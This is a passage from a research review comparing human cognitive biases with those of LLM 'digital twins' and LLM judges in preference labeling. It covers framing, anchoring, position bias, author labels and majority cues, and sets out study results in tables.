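| Linda problem | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Probability matching | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| **All sixteen effects** | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

GPT-4.1-mini twins had matched the framing effect well, but only one of the six new models showed it. The three DeepSeek models avoided risk about equally under both descriptions. Whether twins appear to reproduce framing effects therefore depends on which model is tested.

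Only the Linda problem and false consensus appeared in all seven models. Zhang and Ma suggest that the Linda problem appears in every model because its description of a politically active woman makes "feminist" a typical continuation of the text. This is plausible, but the problem is also among the most famous in psychology, so the models may have seen it in training.

The number of effects a model reproduced had little to do with how accurately it matched individual answers. All six models scored between 67.8 and 72.0 percent for accuracy. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced the most effects by far but ranked fourth for accuracy, behind two models that reproduced seven effects and one that reproduced six.

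The counts depend somewhat on the scoring. On the base-rate problem, all six models shifted in the same direction as people, but Zhang and Ma count only two as reproducing the human effect. Several of the others often just repeated the stated percentage, which people seldom do. Scoring decisions like this could explain a gap between 6 and 7 effects, but not the gap between 5 and 11.

### New products and familiar defaults

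The sixteen experiments are well known, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) reduced this problem by inviting the same participants back for 19 further studies, many with new material. They gave each twin, now running on GPT-4.1, all of the person's earlier answers, including those from the bias experiments. They also prompted the model to account for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

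One study tested two effects of adding a third option to a choice between two. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a cheap basic printer and a better, more expensive one. In the attraction effect, adding a third printer that costs as much as the better one but is slightly worse makes more people choose the better one. In the compromise effect, adding an even better and more expensive printer also makes more people choose the second printer, because it is now the middle option.

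The attraction effect conflicts with the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that each option has a fixed value. If values are fixed, a new option can take choices away from the existing ones but never add to them. The effect could also matter when people labeling responses choose among several at once.

Peng and colleagues had 501 people, and models imitating each of them, choose among newly written descriptions of printers, televisions and phone plans. Each person and each model made one choice between two options and two choices among three.

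| Effect | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Present | Absent, with a nonsignificant shift in the opposite direction |
| Compromise | Absent overall | Significant shift in the opposite direction |

The result for the attraction effect looks like erasure, but the twins had little room to show the effect because they already chose the target, the option that the extra one should help, far more often than people did. The gap was about 2.8 on the Bradley-Terry scale, enough to turn a 50 percent share into 94 percent. The compromise result is harder to explain this way, since the twins moved a long way down from that high level. People showed no overall compromise effect, so the twins' result is closer to a model-only effect than to a reversal. However, an exploratory analysis found a compromise effect among people who took longer over their choices, so carelessness may have hidden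 it in the overall result.

A second study compared two default effects, in which people tend to keep the option they have been given. Peng and colleagues used the wording of a famous 2003 experiment for organ donation and changed the company names in an older scenario for green energy.

| Decision | Effect of the default on people | Effect of the default on twins |
|---|---|---|
| Organ donation, original wording | None detected | Large |
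| Green energy, changed names | Large | None detected |

When the scenario made everyone a donor by default, 88 percent of twins remained donors, compared with 61 percent of people. The twins' choices matched the published result but not what the people in the study did. A study of misinformation found the same pattern. A reminder to think about accuracy made twins more discerning about false headlines, as earlier research would predict, but had no reliable effect on people.

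Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that twins show effects they have read about but lose them in new situations. The attraction test supports them. The green energy test is weaker support than it seems, because changing two company names does not make a scenario unfamiliar. New material also doesn't always weaken an effect. After writing about something they were grateful for, twins reported a larger increase in gratitude than people did.

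### How an effect disappears

These studies suggest three ways for a human effect to vanish when a model answers.

Anchors influence people's estimates because people who don't know the answer start from the number they have just seen, but a model that recalls the answer doesn't need a starting point. When asked for the number of African countries, Qwen 2.5 Max answered correctly 99.95 percent of the time, Gemma 99.32 percent and gpt-oss-120b 92.95 percent. The persona made almost no difference, although many of the real participants clearly didn't know the number. The DeepSeek models did show an anchoring effect on this question, so having the fact in the training data does not guarantee that a model will use it.

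Recall can remove an anchoring effect only when the model has learned a fact that answers the question. No such fact determines what a cordless keyboard is worth to a particular student, or how much better one poem is than another. The result for African countries suggests that AI labelers may resist anchors when they check a date, but it gives little reason to expect the same when they judge tone.

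**Twins choose the textbook answer more often than people do.** In the probability-matching experiment, people repeatedly guess which of two outcomes will occur. If one outcome occurs 70 percent of the time, the textbook answer is to guess it every time, which is right 70 percent of the time. Many people instead guess it about 70 percent of the time, which is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). About 30 percent of the participants always chose the likelier outcome, compared with all of the twins in all seven models.

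Zhang and Ma suggest that training on human feedback may suppress intuitive answers by rewarding correct and coherent ones, but neither they nor Toubia and colleagues tested this. Asking models for human-like mistakes does not reliably produce them. Even when instructed to allow for cognitive limits, Peng and colleagues' twins chose the recommended way of handling numerical evidence much more often than people did.

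A model that has memorized a famous problem may give either the correct answer or the usual human one. The twins gave the correct answer on probability matching and the usual human answer on organ donation, so a problem's fame alone does not predict whether a model will erase an effect or exaggerate it. Memorizing either answer would not explain why six of the seven models reversed the sunk cost effect.

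Models imitating different people give answers that are too similar. In Peng and colleagues' data, these "twins" gave answers with a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of 164 measures. On average, a twin's answer was also closer to the same model's answer without personal information (17.5 percent of the scale away) than to the person's own answer (25.2 percent).

When twins' answers vary too little, an effect can disappear or be amplified, depending on where the answers are concentrated. Suppose people's leanings toward accepting an offer follow a bell curve, and twins' leanings vary only a quarter as much. Suppose also that a new wording moves every person and twin toward accepting by half the human standard deviation.

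| Average leaning before the change | People who accept | Twins who accept | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% → 69% | 50% → 98% | 2.5 |
| One standard deviation against | 16% → 31% | 0% → 2% | 0.15 |

In the table, the wording influences every individual equally, and people and twins differ only in how many are close enough to the dividing line to cross it. This is saturation across a population of twins rather than within a single model, and it may explain the Allais result, in which every GPT-4.1-mini twin chose the safer gamble in both forms. Those choices were consistent with expected utility theory, but twins that always pick the safe option would look consistent on any such test.

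These causes can overlap. Twins that all recall the same fact or all choose the textbook answer will vary too little, so low variation is sometimes a result of the other causes. The difference matters to developers because more varied personas might help when twins are merely too alike, but they will not stop a model from using a fact it recalls.

### Why omission bias can vanish or grow

Nearly all twins chose to act in the vaccine problem, which seems to contradict the moral dilemma studies, where Cheung and colleagues found a stronger bias toward inaction in models than in people. Refusal rates were low with GPT-4.1-mini and with most of the other models: 1.3 percent for DeepSeek V3-0324 twins, 9.4 percent for DeepSeek V3.1, 0.2 percent for Qwen and Gemma, and 5.3 percent for gpt-oss-120b. Only DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced the human reluctance.

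The dilemmas came in two versions, one in which an outcome required action and one in which the same outcome required inaction. The vaccine experiment has only one version, so it gives a single refusal rate. Psychologists interpret refusal as omission bias because accepting the vaccine halves the risk of death. But some people may have refused for other reasons, such as distrust of vaccines, so the ratio of 45 to 4 percent does not measure omission bias alone.

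The vaccine problem also has a numerical answer, since 5 percent is less than 10, while a question such as whether to quit a job that helps others does not. A preference for textbook answers would therefore push models toward action on the vaccine problem but have no clear effect on the job question. The answer format may also matter, because participants used a four-point scale to rate how likely they were to take the vaccine. A tendency to answer "no", which contributed to the bias in some studies of dilemmas, could not directly affect their ratings.

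Another explanation, from Toubia and colleagues, is that the models view medicine more favorably than people do. Their twins all approved of the doctor's decision in the outcome-bias experiment, even when the operation failed. Toubia and colleagues also note that vaccination is politically divisive and that models may be poor at expressing conservative views. In the same survey, about 45 percent of people supported more deportations, while 74 percent of twins opposed them. But Zhang and Ma's results fit the medical explanation less well, because the two older DeepSeek models and Qwen showed outcome bias and still accepted the vaccine almost every time.

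No one has yet given the same twins both the vaccine problem and the moral dilemmas, so it is unclear how much each of these explanations matters. A developer who measures a labeler's omission bias on moral dilemmas should not assume that it has the same bias, or even one in the same direction, when it labels medical advice.

### Whether twins can replace some of the people

Twins may reproduce an average effect yet provide no information about which people are responsible for it. If a researcher randomly shuffled the twins' answers to the framing problem among people who had seen the same version, the average effect would not change, but the answers would no longer be matched to the people the twins were imitating.

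The GPT-4.1-mini twins captured almost none of the differences between individuals. Wang and colleagues subtracted the average answer for each version of a problem from both the human and the twin answers, then correlated what was left. A correlation of zero means that a twin's answer doesn't help predict whether its person is more or less inclined to gamble than others who read the same text. For framing, where the twins' average effect was very close to the human one, the correlation was 0.003. Across twelve comparisons, the median was 0.028. The highest, 0.26, came from an experiment on saving lives in which the twins' average effect had the wrong sign.

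Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether twins could reduce the number of people a study needs. Their method collects human answers from a small group and twin answers from both that group and a much larger one:

estimate = average twin answer in the large group + average of (human answer − twin answer) in the small group

Suppose the twins in the large group average 60. In the small group, people average 52 and their twins average 58, so the twins are 6 too high and the estimate is 60 − 6 = 54. Subtracting the twins' average error keeps even badly biased twins from biasing the result. But the estimate becomes more precise only if the twins track differences between people. In the best case, with an optimal weight on the twins' answers and an unlimited supply of them, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers.

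The reduction in variance is the square of the correlation, so weak correlations help very little. A correlation of 0.26 reduces the variance by 6.7 percent, which has about the same effect as adding 7 percent more participants. A correlation of 0.03 reduces it by less than a tenth of one percent. Making up for the loss of 10 percent of participants requires a correlation above about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1), and none of the twelve correlations was that high. The twins never made up the shortfall in 500 simulated studies per comparison, run at the full size of the original experiments.

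The twins may have been given the wrong information, since a personality questionnaire may have little to do with how someone reacts to a disease problem. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a more favorable test using an earlier survey of how American Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. Each twin was given the person's own party, which is directly relevant to these questions. GPT-5.4, the best of six models, was much better than the older GPT-4.1-mini at estimating the differences between the parties, with an average error of 23.3 points compared with 44.8. It was only slightly better at predicting individuals' answers, with an average correlation of 0.22 compared with 0.19. Richer personas did not reliably help.

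The models' shortcomings only partly explain why the twins predict people's answers poorly. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20 between twins and people across their 164 measures. They then trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data plus up to 650 people's real answers to the question being predicted, and its correlation was still below 0.29. Much of how people differ on these questions apparently cannot be predicted from a survey, even one of 500 questions.

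An AI labeler usually has an easier task than a model imitating a particular person. It has to judge which response is better, which models do better than predicting how one labeler differs from the next. In Zhang and Ma's study, correlations were medium to large across the different questions one person answered, but mostly below 0.3 across different people answering one question. A model that imitates individuals poorly may therefore still agree well with human labelers on clear-cut pairs.

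A developer who wants labels that represent a range of people might have thousands of twins vote on each pair, but the vote shares would be much too lopsided wherever the twins are too alike. If the vaccine answers were such votes, the Bradley-Terry formula would score accepting the vaccine 0.2 higher than refusing it based on the human answers, and 3.2 higher based on the twins' answers.

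## Order effects when people and models compare two responses

Position bias, the tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in a pair, is the most heavily tested construction effect in the labeling task itself. Developers are familiar with it in AI labelers. People are usually assumed to have it too, but there is much less evidence about them.

### The swap test

To measure position bias, an experimenter shows a labeler two responses, then shows the same two in the opposite order. If the labeler picks the same position both times, the verdict has switched from one response to the other, which wouldn't happen if the labeler judged only the content.

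Researchers summarize the results in two ways. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the winner changes. The net lean is the share of all verdicts that go to second place minus the share that go to first. Suppose a labeler has to choose a winner, picks first place in both orders on a share f₁ of the pairs, and picks second place in both orders on a share f₂. Then

flip rate = f₁ + f₂

net lean toward second place = f₂ − f₁

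If f₁ and f₂ are both 15 percent, the flip rate is 30 percent and the net lean is zero. The flip rate can therefore be high even when the net lean is small, but it can't be lower than the size of the lean. Some researchers instead report the share of verdicts for second place, which is 50 percent plus half the net lean. A share of 61 percent means a lean of 22 points, so at least 22 percent of the verdicts would flip.

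Flip rates also include random inconsistency. A labeler who picks response A 90 percent of the time in either order has no position bias, but will still give different verdicts on 18 percent of swapped pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). These random flips favor each position equally often, so they raise the flip rate without changing the net lean. Experimenters can separate random flips from position bias by repeating some pairs in the same order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) did this with four small judges and 100 pairs. Repeating a pair never changed the verdict, while swapping the responses changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

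Shaik and colleagues ran their models on their own machines with randomness switched off. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes two judges on a hosted platform that changed some verdicts from one run to the next, even at the setting meant to prevent this. The verdicts changed about equally often in both orders, and the same candidate model won overall every time. One candidate was a lighter version of the other, so a difference in quality may have hidden a position effect. Still, a hosted model's flip rate is hard to interpret without also repeating comparisons in the same order.

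### How much position affects people

In Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data set, people preferred Response 2 more often than Response 1. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five people compare each pair of responses and rate one as "slightly better" to "much better" than the other, with no option for a tie. After averaging, Response 2 won 41.6 percent of the tasks and Response 1 won 36.5 percent, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. On the rest, the labelers' ratings averaged to a tie.

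The researchers suggest that the labelers may have favored the response they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Each pair seems to have had one fixed order, so neither explanation can be tested directly. The labelers also rated each response for helpfulness, and Response 2 scored higher in 39.3 percent of tasks, against 33.9 percent for Response 1. A difference in quality could explain that gap, but so could a recency effect, because the labelers had both responses in front of them when they rated.

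The strength of the preferences is more informative and gives the recency explanation some indirect support. By the published percentages, Response 2 won 56 percent of the slight preferences but only 52 percent of the stronger ones. If Response 2 had generally come from better models, its advantage should have been at least as large among the stronger preferences. We would expect a larger advantage among the slight preferences if some labelers saw no real difference, could not record a tie, and chose the response they had just read.

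In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages and tested for order effects by repeating about 2,000 of the pairs with the responses reversed. Three people judged each pair on a smartphone, explaining their choice aloud, and the majority verdict counted. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. On average, both the people and GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders more than 90 percent of the time, and neither noticeably favored the first or second response.

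These conditions favored consistency. A majority of three is more consistent than a single labeler, and labelers could declare a tie. The researchers also compared every model with every other within a language, so many of the pairs must have put a strong model against one that could barely write the language. The result shows that position has little influence on people when the choice is fairly easy, but not how they would judge two good answers if they had to pick one.

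### How much position affects models

Lee and colleagues ran a swap test on three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model as part of their comparison of human and AI labels. The net leans in the table are calculated from their results.

| Labeler | Same place chosen in both orders | Net lean |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, large | 18% | 16 points to first place |
| PaLM 2, small | 21% | 17 points to second place |
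| PaLM 2, extra small | 56% | 55 points to second place |

Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at judging content and so depend less on position. The flip rates fit that explanation, but the large and small models leaned toward opposite positions by nearly equal amounts. Even the large model changed its verdict on almost a fifth of the pairs, although these were summaries that human labelers had judged with high confidence.

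These models are now several generations old. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including several from early 2026, on MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot questions with human verdicts. It reports how far the win rate of the response shown first was from 50 percent, in either direction. Doubling that figure gives the net lean if the judges rarely called ties.

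| Judge | Net lean, direction not given |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 38 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 point |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | less than 1 point |

The treatment of ties could affect how to read the figures in the middle of the table. If ties count toward the total, a judge with no lean that calls a tie on 10 percent of pairs would appear to have a lean of 10 points. The largest figures are harder to explain this way. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also among the most repeatable judges, with test-retest scores above 0.95, so a judge can be biased and still give consistent verdicts.

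Norman and colleagues conclude that frontier and reasoning models lean less. This is true on average, since the ten models in their newest group leaned about 60 percent as much as the other eleven. But GPT-5.4 leaned about six times as much as its smaller version and more than the much older GPT-4o. The researchers had predicted that three reasoning models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would each lean by less than 10 points, but only Gemini did.

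Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, used material closer to ordinary preference labeling. They took 27,734 pairs of responses from three collections of human preferences, one of them PRISM, and removed prompts with an objectively correct answer. They put the responses in random order and asked three models to choose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response 61.2 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1 percent. The second response therefore led the first by about 22, 6 and 4 percentage points, respectively.

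According to Wedgwood and colleagues, people preferred the second response almost exactly 50 percent of the time. This figure can't show whether people have a position bias on the same pairs, because they had voted earlier, on other platforms with their own layouts, and the researchers randomly assigned the positions afterward. Random assignment puts the human favorite second about half the time, even if everyone had voted for whatever was on the left of their screen. The 50 percent does confirm that the better responses were evenly split between the two positions, so their placement doesn't explain the models' leans toward one position.

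None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Position matters most when two responses are close in quality. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the score of whichever response is second and always picks the higher total. Swapping the order changes its choice exactly when the responses' own scores are less than 0.5 apart. If the differences between scores follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2, that happens on 20 percent of pairs. With a standard deviation of 1, it happens on 38 percent, even though the judge's bias is the same.

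The four judges that Shaik and colleagues tested show a similar difference. They flipped on 17 to 38 percent of MT-Bench comparisons, but on 32 to 50 percent of pairs from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions with one correct and one incorrect response. The JudgeBench responses may differ greatly in quality, but a small model often can't tell which is right. Position bias depends on how close the responses seem to the judge. It can therefore be read as a sign that a model is unsure, an interpretation that *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) also mentions.

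Uncertainty may not fully explain the flips. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict flips from a judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. Given one pair whose verdict flipped and one whose verdict didn't, the classifier identified the one that flipped 62 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the judge. It did better than a prediction based on the judge's stated confidence, its probabilities for the two answers and the difference in length. The activations therefore contain information about susceptibility to flipping that isn't in the usual signs of a close call, although better measures of closeness might capture some of it.

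The same model can favor the first response on one task and the second on another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged pairs of news summaries in both orders. Among the pairs where order affected the outcome, it chose the second summary both times in 273 and the first both times in 27. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model chose the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. Some of this difference could come from the quality of the responses that happened to be first, but the model's preferred position is clearly not fixed.

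The size of the effect varies too. *BayesJudge* also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose the response shown second in both orders on 794 pairs and the one shown first in both orders on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced on the news summaries, favoring the second position on 68 pairs and the first on 38. On MT-Bench, Haiku's lean was just 8 points by Norman and colleagues' measure. A test on one kind of material is therefore a poor basis for certifying a judge for another. *DIAL* (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which order sensitivity varied with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison.

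In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how often eight open-weight models agreed with people's choices between two responses. Agreement averaged 63.0 percent when the response people had chosen was shown first and 69.3 percent when it was shown second. They suggest that a prompt with two full responses is long enough to strain a model's handling of context, and that the second response benefits from being closer to the final instructions.

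Some cases are far more extreme than the average. On summaries, Llama 3.1 70B agreed with people 28 percent of the time when their choice came first and 94 percent when it came second, so it picked the second summary about 83 percent of the time. On helpfulness comparisons, it picked the second response about 56 percent of the time. The lean on summaries is so large that it is hard to describe as a way of settling close calls. Mistral 7B leaned toward the first response on all three tasks, which distance from the instructions cannot explain.

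Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that asking a model to explain itself before giving a verdict made severe position bias more common. They attribute the broader effects of such prompts to the model committing to one line of reasoning and becoming nearly certain, which removes slight preferences from its probabilities. They also found that when position reverses a verdict, the strength of the preference in each order still helps identify the better response. That would make sense if position adds to a judgment of content without replacing it. The study used ordinary chat models told to explain their choice, so the result may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

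### A human effect or a model-only effect

The direction of the effect is only weak evidence that models have inherited it from people. HelpSteer2 leaned toward the second response, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. But the large and small versions of PaLM 2 leaned in opposite directions on the same summaries, and GPT-4o-mini apparently changed direction between tasks. People may also show either primacy or recency, so almost any lean in a model would resemble some human effect.

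The judges differ more clearly in the size of their lean. On the available figures, the human lean is between zero and 5 points. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash are close to the top of that range, and the best judges on MT-Bench are near the bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (22 points) and Qwen 3 8B (38 points) are far outside it. Dividing Claude's lean by the HelpSteer2 figure gives an effect ratio of about 4, but the two were measured on different data, and the human lean may be too close to zero for the ratio to be meaningful.

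Order seems to affect both people and models more when neither response is clearly better. This is weak evidence of a shared cause, because any small bias toward one position would produce the same pattern.

The likely causes also differ. The usual explanations of primacy and recency assume that a person reads one response after the other and relies on memory. A model has the full text of both responses when it gives its verdict, and its lean may depend on the length of the prompt or where the instructions are. The large leans are therefore best treated as model-only effects unless someone finds a comparable lean in people. Judges such as GPT-5.1 may still be reproducing a human effect. *PARIKSHA* ran the only swap test that both people and a model took, but it found hardly any effect in either, so there was little to compare.

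### The missing comparison

To settle the question, researchers would need to show the same pairs in both orders to people and to current models, with the same instructions and the same rule about ties. Each person should see a pair in only one order, because someone who sees both may remember the first verdict. Some pairs should appear twice in the same order to measure random inconsistency, and a separate group should rate how close the responses are. The researchers should report f₁ and f₂ for the models and can report the net lean at each level of closeness for people, since each person sees only one order.

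Ten thousand independent human verdicts would be enough to distinguish a net lean of 5 points from none, since the margin of error would be about 2 points. Existing votes might be sufficient for the human half of the study. If a platform randomized and recorded the position of each response, researchers could calculate people's lean from those votes and then give models the same pairs in both orders.

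A further variation could test the cause by moving the instructions from the end of the prompt to the beginning, or by adding irrelevant text between the second response and the request for a verdict. If models favor the second response because it is closer to the instructions, as He and colleagues propose, either change should weaken that preference. A similar change for people, such as moving the on-screen question from below the responses to above them, would show whether distance also affects their verdicts.

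## Anchors, source labels and answer formats in preference labeling

Unlike the order of two responses, an earlier score, the name of a response's author or a majority opinion gives a labeler information about the responses, or seems to. Automated systems often leave such details in an AI labeler's prompt, for instance when a rejected answer comes back for a second evaluation. Developers also decide whether labelers rate responses one at a time or compare them directly. Researchers have tested how these details and the choice of format affect AI labelers, but they have rarely given people the same task.

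### Earlier scores

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score from an earlier evaluation changes the score a judge gives next. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 answers of moderate to good quality, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models rated each answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The answers were the same in all three conditions.

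| Condition | What the prompt added |
|---|---|
| No metadata | Nothing |
| Revision | A note that the answer was a revision |
| Earlier score | The same note, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and an earlier score below 4 |

The researchers drew the earlier scores at random, so the scores contained no information about the answers. They kept the scores below 4 because a system of this kind sends only rejected answers back for revision. The next table compares the third condition with the first. Cohen's d is the change divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

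| Judge | Change in average score | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 points |
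| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 points |

The change in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, and the two increases in acceptance were within the margin of error. The study used 192,000 calls but only 20 answers, so the results could differ on other texts. For Claude, the plausible range for the change in score is −0.25 to −1.14.

In the classic experiments, a higher anchor produced a higher answer. GPT-4.1 showed this pattern when it rated a summary, with each additional point in the earlier score raising the new score by about 0.27 points. It did not show the pattern when it rated a piece of creative writing. Without metadata, it assigned 93 percent probability to a score of 5. With an earlier score in the prompt, it assigned almost 100 percent probability to a 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. This looks more like a fixed penalty for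 an answer that has already failed once than like anchoring. This experiment can't be used to separate the two explanations, because every earlier score was a failing one and the prompt added an attempt number along with the score.

The judges' average shift was largest on factual questions (0.34 points), slightly smaller on summaries and creative writing, and close to zero on code review (0.05). Digital twins, by contrast, resisted an anchor on a factual question when the model could recall the answer, the number of African countries. A judge that knows the relevant facts still has to decide how many points a correct answer deserves, which it can't determine by recalling those facts.

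Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real messages that people had sorted into three categories for a compliance system. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of these errors without metadata, but only 11.3 percent when the prompt included the old wrong label. A note saying only that the case was a revision made little difference (23.0 percent), so the drop must come from the wrong label or the attempt number. When the researchers added a made-up wrong label to the prompts for the 219 messages the classifier had labeled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent.

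People supplied the correct labels for these messages without seeing an earlier label, and no people rated the 20 answers, so the study cannot show whether the judges reproduce, amplify or erase a human effect. It is also unclear whether a good labeler should show no effect, because the prompts presented the earlier scores as genuine, and a person who learned that a colleague had rejected an answer might reasonably look harder for faults.

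All the judges in this study evaluated one item at a time. If a judge compared two responses and only one came with an earlier score, a penalty as large as Claude's could easily decide the result when the two were otherwise close.

### The author of a response

LLM judges often rate their own writing highly, but this may be because they favor a familiar style or because the writing is good. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced writing with a selection task. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions of characters, events, settings and styles. The same models then judged these selections on four seven-point scales, including originality and coherence.

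Without labels, most judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. This preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

For the main test, the researchers paired one of a judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost equally. They showed the judge each selection twice, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, while the true author made no measurable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabeled scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised their scores for work labeled as their own, GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's,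 and six judges did both.

Chae and colleagues left out the names of real models because those names carry reputations. In an earlier study they describe, the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them.

They repeated the test with full research proposals, rated from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A judge that simply favored anything labeled as its own should have raised all three scores. Perhaps the label also changes what kind of work the judge expects, although the study was not designed to test this.

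*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) studied how labels for the type of author affected five small open-weight judges. In the main test, one language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary. The researchers labeled one as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older summarization program, then swapped the labels. Under the first labeling, all of the movement in the verdicts was in the direction the labels favored, but after the swap, almost none was. This is odd for a label effect, since a judge that preferred one type of author should have changed direction when the labels were swapped. The measure is also only the share of movement in the favored direction, so 100 percent could describe a very small shift.

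The researchers also revealed the original labels after a judge had decided under swapped ones, and 76 to 85 percent of the verdicts changed. Asking the judge again may have caused some of these changes by itself, and the researchers had no comparison with unchanged labels to rule this out.

Neither study included human raters, so neither tests whether its label effects match human ones. Chae and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xin Sun and colleagues that covered both people and LLM judges, but it concerned trust rather than preference.

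### Majority opinions

One study directly compares how models and people respond to a stated majority opinion, although the models are old. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced the CoBBLEr benchmark and tested 16 models on pairs of answers to 50 questions. One test added a made-up statistic to the prompt, such as "85% of people believe that System Star is better." People recruited online judged pairs from the same pool, with the same sentence included.

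Labelers saw each pair twice, with the statistic favoring a different answer each time, and counted as influenced if they chose the favored answer both times. A labeler who ignored the statistic and had a firm view would choose the favored answer only once, but one guessing at random would choose it both times on 25 percent of pairs.

Koo and colleagues also tested adding an irrelevant remark, such as that one system likes to eat apples and oranges, and adding a statistic that 0 percent of people preferred a given system. The table shows how often labelers chose the answer mentioned in the added sentence.

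| Labeler | 85% prefer it | 0% prefer it | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47% | not tested | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 86% | 0% | 6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 81% | 79% | 78% |

When a sentence added to the prompt said that most people preferred one answer, ChatGPT and Vicuna chose that answer about equally often, but for different reasons. ChatGPT stopped choosing it when told that nobody preferred it, so it was responding to the reported opinion. Vicuna chose whichever answer the added sentence mentioned, even if the sentence was about fruit. Testing only with the majority claim would have made both models appear to follow majority opinion.

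People and models judged the same kind of pairs, so their effects can be compared as a ratio. ChatGPT's 86 percent is 1.8 times the human figure of 47 percent. If 25 points of each figure came from guessing, the ratio is 61 to 22, or about 2.8. ChatGPT therefore showed a larger effect than people did. So did most of the other models, since ten of the 16 followed the majority on more than 70 percent of pairs, but GPT-4 did not show the effect.

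The amplification may be smaller than it looks, because the same person saw both versions of a pair and could have noticed that 85 percent of people supposedly preferred first one answer and then the other. A model judges each version separately, so it cannot notice the contradiction.

In another CoBBLEr test, the prompt gave the real names of the models that wrote the answers. GPT-4 picked the answer in the same position in both orders on 23 percent of pairs when the models were anonymous and on 79 percent when they were named. Koo and colleagues did not run this test on people because they assumed that names would not affect them. That assumption may have been true in 2023, but many people now have opinions about particular chatbots.

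### Ratings and direct choices

Ratings and direct choices may conflict, as prices and choices did in the experiments on bets. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of label for the same pairs of responses, from people and from GPT-3.5. Labelers either rated each response from 1 to 7 or chose the better of the two. They then converted the ratings into choices by checking which response was rated higher, and compared these with the direct choices.

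The two formats disagreed on 59.4 percent of the human comparisons and 58 percent of the model's, according to the paper's tables, though its introduction swaps the two figures. Most of these disagreements involve ties, so the similar rates are not clear evidence that the model reproduces the human effect.

| Result | People (500 comparisons) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
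| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

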